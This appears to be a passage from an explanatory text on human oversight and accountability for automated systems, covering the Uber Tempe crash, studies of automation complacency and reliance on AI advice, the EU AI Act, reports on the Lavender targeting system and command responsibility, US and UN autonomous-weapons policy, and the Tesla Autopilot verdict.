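| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
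| 0.02 | Disengages because Vasquez has taken the wheel | Steers left |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Each time its label for Herzberg changed, it treated her as a new object, so it failed to detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Uber also hadn't designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although it knew that they did and trained its operators to watch for them.

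Uber's engineers also worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they designed the software to wait one second before braking hard, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards, the car braked if it could still prevent a collision within Uber's braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

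The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had set both to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. It did this because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. In the simulations, its automatic braking avoided her in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

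### What the operator could have done

Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond. But Vasquez spent 34% of the drive looking down while the car was moving, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone.

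Even an immediate alert from the software would probably have come too late for her to stop, because the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and stopping from 44 mph took 2.1 seconds at full braking. She had to spot the danger herself, while the car gave no sign that anything was wrong.

People are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail. The NTSB cites research on *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying close attention to such machines. Operators are less likely to notice a failure when the machine is more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

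Uber's decisions made the problem worse. It originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. Uber had reason to worry, because the few checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones.

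### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. The agency does not assign blame, however, and federal law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so Polk, the prosecutor of another county, decided whether to charge the company. In a March 2019 letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case so that the local prosecutor could consider other charges, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB adopted its final report, which included findings about Uber's management,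 eight months later.

Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. As Newsday (2023) reported, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, because with only one employee in the car a crash was just a matter of time. Uber had paid Herzberg's family compensation in a settlement soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019).

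Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, discusses the Tempe crash as a possible example of a wider pattern, in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming this person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

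One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, and the instrument the operators relied on misled them. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots failed to recover. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots had failed.

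Vasquez fits the pattern less well. If she had been looking at the road, she could have seen Herzberg and braked. She probably deserves some of the blame, so the problem is mainly that nobody else was held responsible. Nobody needs to explain a neural network to see that Uber's managers gave her a task that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague and rarely checked on her. They had months to reconsider these decisions, far longer than the few seconds Vasquez had to react.

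Elish does not think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. The technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine could tell it was giving overdoses only when patients complained of pain, and the blame went to the manufacturer. An operator who could in theory have stepped in is much easier to blame.

### An experiment on feeling responsible

Vasquez could brake or steer at any time. Other overseers may have far fewer options, and *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects their sense of responsibility. The study analysed results from 274 people who each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The participant then saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

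A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. On the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

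Those with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The other three groups did not differ significantly, so removing options made little difference to how responsible people felt as long as at least two remained.

The single-option group also made better and faster decisions, which is unsurprising because the AI was always right and they only had to accept its choice. More surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six. In this experiment, restricting the overseers improved the results only when it left them no alternatives to choose between. They could still reject the one remaining action, but across all groups people rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

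Nobody could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, yet participants with six options felt more responsible for it than participants with one. Their mistake was reasonable, since they could not know that the other five actions would have failed too. A company could therefore make its operators feel responsible without giving them any real control, by adding buttons that do nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

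Conversely, an operator may feel blameless because the machine was in charge, yet still be at fault for skipping checks she had agreed to do. Her feelings might matter in practice if they affect how carefully she works, but the experiment did not test this. The participants also probably had little experience with drones, and nothing real was at stake.

The researchers also asked how responsible the developer and the AI system were. Participants held the developer about equally responsible however many options they themselves had been given. The paper is inconsistent about the AI system, because its abstract reports no change but its results show a difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible, although most philosophers deny that a computer system can be morally responsible. The researchers did not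 ask about the organisation that deployed the drone, whose counterpart in the Tempe case was Uber.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Many overseers receive advice from an AI system and make the final decision themselves. They improve the outcome only if they can tell when the advice is wrong. Researchers say people show *appropriate reliance* when they follow correct advice and override incorrect advice.

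Buijsman cites an experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from an AI system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their minds. They were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. These figures are a little puzzling, because switching to a much more accurate adviser's answer in 28% of disagreements should have raised their accuracy by several percentage points. Perhaps they switched at the wrong moments, or the AI did worse than usual on the reviews they saw.

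Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how ordinary people respond to a model's stated accuracy and to the accuracy they observe. By Buijsman's account, people told that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told 60% still agreed with it 75% of the time. Experience had a somewhat larger effect. After feedback showing that the model had been right in only 55% of cases, agreement settled at around 75%, compared with 85–90% when the model had been right every time. Agreement is only a rough measure of reliance, since people may reach the same answer on their own. Still, a hospital should not expect a line about accuracy in the instructions to change its nurses' behaviour much.

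A more accurate system can even lead to worse decisions. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI assistance. They judged the applicants' mathematical ability, which an international test had already measured (Collins, *Human-AI collaboration*, 2024). Buijsman reports that recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, much as research on complacency would predict.

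More experienced recruiters did better than others when the AI was 75% accurate but worse when it was 85% accurate, apparently because they trusted their own judgement more. An expert who overrules an AI may correct its mistakes if the system is weak, but may introduce new ones if it is strong.

### Whether explanations improve oversight

An obvious remedy is to show the overseer why the system gave its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), researchers added written explanations to AI advice, and appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people became no better at catching mistakes, overriding 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers caution against concluding that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

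The triage model missed 40 of the 500 urgent patients in its tests. If nurses using it did as well as the participants without explanations, they would catch 16 of those 40, and the other 24 would still wait. Nurses are trained and the participants may not have been, so the real figure could be quite different, but a hospital could measure it.

Some explanations might do harm. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measured how often people switched to correct advice after starting with a wrong answer, and how often they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong. People who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people whose explanations only listed the important features. But their rate of keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The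 range is wide, but the results suggest that examples make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right.

Giving people something to check the advice against may be better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used an AI system's explanations tended to trust the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. These are correlations, and the first was weak. Sceptical people may be more likely to look at the evidence.

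The man with sepsis shows why the difference could matter. An explanation might have shown the nurse that his normal heart rate had lowered his score, which sounds reassuring and might have led her to accept the advice even faster. It would have helped her only if she also knew that he was taking a beta-blocker and that the drug can hide a fast heart rate. She would have learned those facts from his medication list and her training, not from the model.

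### The AI Act's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

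The Act did not exist when Herzberg died, and would not have applied in Arizona, but Uber's arrangement would have met much of this on paper. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, including instruction in the software's limitations, a written test and a driving test. She could take control by braking, steering or pressing a knob. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge about the system as a factor in the crash. She lacked support, which the Act mentions without saying how much is enough. With some exceptions, the Act requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, but it has no such rule for most other high-risk systems.

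A developer can also easily meet the duty to keep overseers aware of over-reliance formally, by putting a warning in the instructions, but Yin and colleagues' results suggest that people who receive a warning will not necessarily act on it. Article 26's requirement for competence is sensible, though Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters did not always do better.

Faas and colleagues think an overseer who can only approve or ignore a recommendation might satisfy the Act's demand for human involvement. They argue that regulators should not accept this arrangement when neither option can prevent the harm. Regulators could base this position on the word "effectively" in Article 14, but the Act sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch.

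Regulators could ask for evidence that human overseers catch errors, instead of a description of the controls. A hospital could give its nurses a set of past cases, including some with scores it knew were wrong, and count how many of those they corrected. It would also have to count how often they overruled correct scores, because a nurse who called every patient urgent would catch every score that was too low. If the nurses caught few errors under realistic time pressure, the hospital could not fairly treat them as the main safeguard, or blame a nurse alone for the next error she missed.

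### What an operator needs

An operator needs to know what the system is for and where it is likely to fail, in terms she can use on the job. Vasquez needed to know that the software might not react to someone crossing away from a crosswalk, and that any alert could come too late, but she did not need to know how it labelled objects. The triage nurse needs to know that the model misses one in four urgent patients on beta-blockers, and which of her patients take them. Neither could tell from an overall accuracy figure when to doubt the system.

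The nurse also needs enough time to check. She accepted the model's advice after nine seconds, which is not long enough to look through a patient's medicines unless they are already on the screen. If the hospital expects her to check, it has to schedule enough staff to give her the time.

Authority requires more than an override button. A nurse who calls a doctor for a patient the model has marked "routine" will sometimes be wrong. If her manager questions every such call and never asks about the times she followed the model, she will learn to follow it. Her authority is also of little use if, like the drone overseers on their last flight, she can do nothing that would help.

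Sometimes nobody can give the operator enough time, so the developer has to make the machine safer instead. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's automatic braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to account for people crossing the road anywhere. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, the car began braking without an operator's help more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit Herzberg.

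## What a commander must know before approving an AI-selected target

Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking up at the road. An officer who approves an air strike usually cannot see the person it is meant to kill, and has to trust a file that analysts and their software have put together. If the software has picked the wrong person, the officer may have no way of noticing.

### The reports about Lavender

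In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published *Lavender*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham. Six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials, told him that the military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants whom it could kill. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account, wrote that Lavender reportedly scored people from 1 to 100 and marked up to 37,000 of them.

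By Abraham's account, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen someone or reading the underlying intelligence, and they treated its output "as if it were a human decision". One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). A woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the militant groups had no women in their armed wings.

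The Israeli military (IDF) denied much of this in a response to the *Guardian*. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said that its rules require analysts to verify each target independently, and that commanders assess expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

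Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the IDF's account with the officers' and finds them partly consistent. In both, software combines intelligence on suspected militants and people make the final decision. The IDF mostly cited its rules, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did, so the rules may have existed without everyone following them. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the software made predictions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully settle such disputes unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that Lavender and three other digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

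### What an officer can learn from an error rate

Suppose the officers' account is right, and an officer approves 1,000 people from the list knowing only that 10% of the people on it are not militants. She can expect about 100 of them to be misidentified. Even if she approves only 20, there is an 88% chance that at least one is misidentified, assuming the errors are independent. She can't tell which, because all she knows about any one man is that there is a one in ten chance he is not a militant.

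The error rate is uncertain. If the staff had checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 13%. Abraham's sources also said that the army sometimes defined militants more broadly, and that Lavender then marked police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate measured under a narrow definition would no longer apply once the army broadened it.

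The officer should also ask what "90% accurate" means. The staff reportedly checked people Lavender had already marked, so the figure meant that nine in ten of those people were militants. Another supplier might mean that its system classifies 90% of the whole population correctly. If that system were right about 90% of each group in a population of 30,000 militants and 970,000 other adults, it would mark 27,000 militants and 97,000 other people. Only 22% of the people it marked would be militants.

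Some people on a list are also much more likely than others to be there by mistake. According to Abraham, Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 had such a phone and 30 of them were not militants. The error rate would be 50% for that group and about 7% for everyone else. An officer who knew about the phone could ask who was carrying it now, but one who knew only the average error rate would have no reason to treat these 60 differently.

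A quick check might not help much. In the table below, 10 of the 100 people wrongly marked as militants are women. A proper review of the intelligence takes half an hour per person, catches 80 of the 100 mistakes and wrongly clears 45 of the 900 militants. These figures are invented, except for the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds.

| Check | Time for 1,000 people | People approved | Approved by mistake | Share of approvals that are wrong |
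|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Confirming that the target is male, 20 seconds each | 5.6 hours | 990 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Reviewing the intelligence, 30 minutes each | 500 hours | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |

The full review would spare 70 people whom the 20-second check would not. Ten analysts working ten hours a day could finish it in five days.

None of these figures covers the other people in the building. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes another reported system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when people marked by Lavender returned home, often to their families. Abraham's sources said that early in the war, the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The IDF denies making such assessments by category. Whichever account is correct, an officer who had identified a militant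 correctly would still need to know who was at home with him.

### The duty to take precautions

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilians. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the basic duty to take precautions as binding on every state.

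How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones. An officer with seconds to respond to an incoming missile can check very little, but one deciding whether to bomb a man asleep at home often has more time. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by The Conversation said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". If so, that was partly because the software produced targets faster than people could check them, a problem the army could have fixed by attacking fewer people or assigning more analysts. The army could reply that militants who escape while analysts read files will go on to kill its soldiers or civilians. The law lets the army consider that risk, and no treaty sets a minimum time for reviewing a target.

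The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt is enough. If a 10% chance of error is enough, the officer cannot approve anyone on the list without checking further, but if it is not, she could approve them all.

The IDF stresses that commanders judge proportionality on the information available to them before a strike, not on its results. This is the usual legal standard, and it protects officers from being judged in hindsight. But it also makes it important to ask what information was available. If the officer never opened an available file showing that the phone had changed hands, she can't simply say that she didn't know.

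The officer needs to know what the system is for, how often it is wrong and for whom, and why it marked this man. The last point matters more to the officer than it did to the triage nurse, because the officer can check a reason such as a phone number against other intelligence. This fits what Tomsett and colleagues expected of commanders.

### Command responsibility

When a strike kills the wrong person, a court might want to prosecute someone more senior than the officer who approved it. International criminal law allows this under a doctrine called *command responsibility*, which makes commanders liable for failing to control their forces. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must show that the forces committed a crime as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly. They must also prove three things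 about the commander:

- *Effective control*: the commander had the practical ability to prevent the crimes or punish those who committed them.
- *Knowledge*: the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing crimes or were about to.
- *Failure to act*: the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

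The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, shows how hard it can be for prosecutors to prove the last condition. His troops committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic, and in 2016 the court convicted him as their commander. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how difficult it was for him to investigate troops in another country.

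The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to unforeseen machine errors. It presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, but a computer program cannot commit one, and the officer who approved the strike may not have committed one either. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, and an officer who honestly believed that the target was a militant did not intend to attack a civilian. In that case, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. And if nobody could have foreseen the error, the commander could not have known about it.

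According to the officers in the Lavender reports, the army had measured the system's error rate and gone ahead anyway. Some courts might consider that reckless. In 2003, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness could ever be enough under it. A defendant could also point out that human analysts choose the wrong people too. To answer that, prosecutors would need to know how often the analysts were wrong without Lavender, and nobody has published that figure.

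A commander who orders subordinates to approve targets without checking them can be prosecuted for the order itself. In *Gaza*, a statement on the military's digital tools, Human Rights Watch argues that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on a tool's output without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. The group adds that this would be a war crime only if there were criminal intent. A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty, though victims' families have few places to claim it.

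An investigator would need a record of the man's score, the intelligence behind it, what the officer opened and how long she spent. The military holds this record and can classify it, so the man's family might never learn that software was involved.

### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

In a 2007 paper called *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argued that armies should not use weapons that choose their own targets. His argument resembles Matthias's, but he starts from the ethics of war. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe this to the people killed. He then considers who could be responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime:

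1. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limitations, and they can't control what a truly autonomous system will choose.
2. The commander who sent it into battle did not choose its targets either, so it would be unfair to blame her for its choices.
3. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

If nobody can be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, using it is wrong. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not fully control but are not responsible enough to be punished for them.

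One reply is that commanders already answer for weapons they do not fully understand. An artillery officer may know nothing about the chemistry of explosives, but she knows roughly how far shells land from where she aims, and she is responsible if she fires at a target too close to a village. Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for shells that go astray, but thinks holding them responsible becomes unfair when the weapon chooses its own targets.

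The artillery comparison is helpful, but it doesn't account for mistaken identity, which matters for systems like Lavender. The officer can allow for inaccurate shells by choosing targets away from civilians. That distance doesn't protect a man wrongly identified as a target, because a bomb that lands exactly where she aimed can still kill him. To allow for that error, she would have to check who he is.

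Commanders also answer for subordinates whose minds they cannot inspect. They know more about software in one respect, because they can test it on thousands of past cases. But a commander can ask an analyst why he chose a target, and the analyst risks punishment if he lies or is careless. The analyst might also notice something the software was never built to consider, such as that the suspect drives an ambulance. These differences are reasons to keep an analyst involved, but they don't show that a commander who removes him is blameless.

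Sparrow's argument does not directly apply to Lavender, because a person approved each target. It becomes relevant if the approval was only a formality. But in that case, it seems fair to blame whoever decided that 20 seconds per target was enough, because they knew or could have known the error rate and had time to think. Uber's managers made a similar decision when they put only one person in each car. A well-tested weapon that makes a rare mistake after everyone has taken proper care is a harder case for Sparrow's critics. Königs would probably call that a tragic accident, while Sparrow thinks war requires more than this from those who kill.

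### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase *meaningful human control* in 2013, in the debate about autonomous weapons. It means that a human should do more than press a button whenever a light comes on. Definitions differ, but most require that someone understands the weapon and the situation, has enough time and information to decide on the attack, and can be held accountable for it.

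Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more precise version in 2018, with two conditions. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge. Under *tracing*, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

According to the officers, Lavender did badly on both conditions. The reason that matters is whether a man is a militant, but the system responded to patterns that militants often share with their relatives or with police officers. An officer who checked only that the target was male did not understand enough to satisfy the second condition. Whoever measured the error rate and approved the use of the lists might have satisfied it, which again suggests looking further up the chain of command.

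Requiring a human to approve every strike would not guarantee meaningful control. It might even be worse than no rule if it lets an army present a 20-second approval as a safeguard. Where there is no time for a human decision, as in missile defence, people have to control the weapon beforehand by deciding where, when and at what it may fire.

### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every target.

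Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend bases or ships against incoming weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals if there is an urgent military need.

The directive also requires training to ensure that operators and commanders know a system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The department's "traceable" principle, one of five it adopted for AI in 2020, requires that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". It also calls for auditable data sources and methods.

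These requirements are sensible but vague. The department could have required commanders to know at least the error rate, when it was measured and which kinds of people the system tends to misidentify. An officer told only that the system was "90% accurate" would struggle to show that her understanding was appropriate, but the wording does not clearly rule out such limited knowledge. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability and other issues.

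More seriously, the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes some that suggest targets to an operator, so the directive might cover targeting software that is part of a weapon. But it may not cover software that gives analysts a list of names at all.

This matters more as armed forces rely more on such software. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which was built for intelligence and targeting, a formal long-term programme. CSIS complains that people still read the directive as covering drones and munitions, and wants it to cover the software that directs them too. But CSIS's proposed definition of an autonomous weapon still requires that the software can engage targets without further human intervention. Read literally, that definition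 would exclude a system whose targets an officer approves in 20 seconds.

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which argues for tighter definitions. The memorandum orders training on what AI systems can and cannot do. It also makes commanders accountable for respecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but its section on accountability does not mention strikes that kill the wrong people.

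### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on rules. On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The decision starts work on a text but leaves open whether the text will be legally binding. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

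The talks concern weapons that can identify and engage targets with little or no human oversight. A state could argue that they don't cover software like Lavender because people approve the strikes. To rule out that argument, the negotiators would have to define oversight, for instance by requiring that whoever approves a target has seen the evidence against that person. Any of the convention's 128 parties could block such a requirement, because they decide by consensus. Some observers and former military officers therefore think states should be prepared to negotiate outside the convention.

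## A fatal Tesla crash in court and Europe's rule for defects that are hard to prove

A company sued in the United States generally has to hand over its records, unlike a military that classifies them, and a jury may then decide whether the company has to pay. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a crash that involved Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal, this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash.

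### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road in Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers within the lane and controls the car's speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on roads like this one, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

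McGee never denied that he had been careless. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). If he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before reaching it at his speed. He also knew that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at signs. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

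The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alert and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual alert, without giving a reason.

McGee settled with the victims. Angulo and Benavides's family then pursued Tesla, which argued that McGee alone was to blame.

### The missing crash data

The car had recorded what its cameras detected. Just after the crash, it sent this record, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot, to the company's servers and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre about two months after the crash. A technician copied some data for him but said it was corrupted.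 For years afterwards, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot.

In 2024, the victims' lawyers got the computers back from the police and enlisted a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had a following for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Within minutes of starting on a copy of the computer's contents, he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, although one of its engineers testified that someone had probably deleted the server copy. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the snapshot on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the victims' side had spent to retrieve it.

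The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The victims' lawyers said this proved that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee, while Tesla said it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

These claims are compatible. At 62 mph, the car covered 170 feet in just under two seconds. If it could brake as hard as Uber's Volvo in the Tempe crash, it needed about 135 feet to stop. To stop in time, it had to brake fully within about 0.4 seconds of detecting the Tahoe, while McGee had far longer to react. Braking later would still have made the impact less severe.

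### Two tests for a defective design

The plaintiffs sued under *strict liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by its defective product even without proof that the manufacturer was careless. They still had to show that the car or its warnings were defective and that the defect helped cause the crash.

Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product was less safe than ordinary buyers would expect, whether they used it for its intended purpose or in another foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test*, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under Florida law, jurors must also consider what was technically possible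 when the company made the product, so they don't judge a 2019 car by 2025 standards.

Advertisements, manuals and surveys can show what buyers expected, but the risk-utility test needs figures on how designs perform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a manufacturer's cars brake for objects outside their lane would prevent 12 serious crashes a year but cause 15, because other drivers would run into cars that had braked for nothing. That design would not be a reasonable alternative, but it might well be if it caused only three. Engineers could estimate both numbers from road tests without knowing how the software recognises a parked car.

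The victims' lawyers argued that the Model S should have had three features it lacked:

| Missing feature | Argument against Tesla | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A *geofence*, which stops drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet it worked on Card Sound Road | More than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, and only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, had a geofence |
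| A camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road | Tesla only checked for hands on the wheel | Only four cars used such cameras at the time |
| Warnings and braking for obstacles outside the lane | The car had detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian | No car on sale in 2019 would have avoided the crash, and false alarms can cause crashes too |

They also argued that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about Autopilot's limits. Tesla replied that McGee had never read the manual and had ignored the alerts on his screen.

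### What the jury had to understand

To decide between these arguments, the jurors needed to understand four things:

- *Where drivers could use Autopilot.* They had to compare the roads Tesla had designed it for with the roads where it let drivers switch it on.
- *How Tesla monitored drivers.* A driver who kept ignoring reminders got a "strikeout", which locked him out of Autopilot. McGee had 23 in three months. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash.
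- *What Tesla had led people to expect.* In a commercial, it had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.
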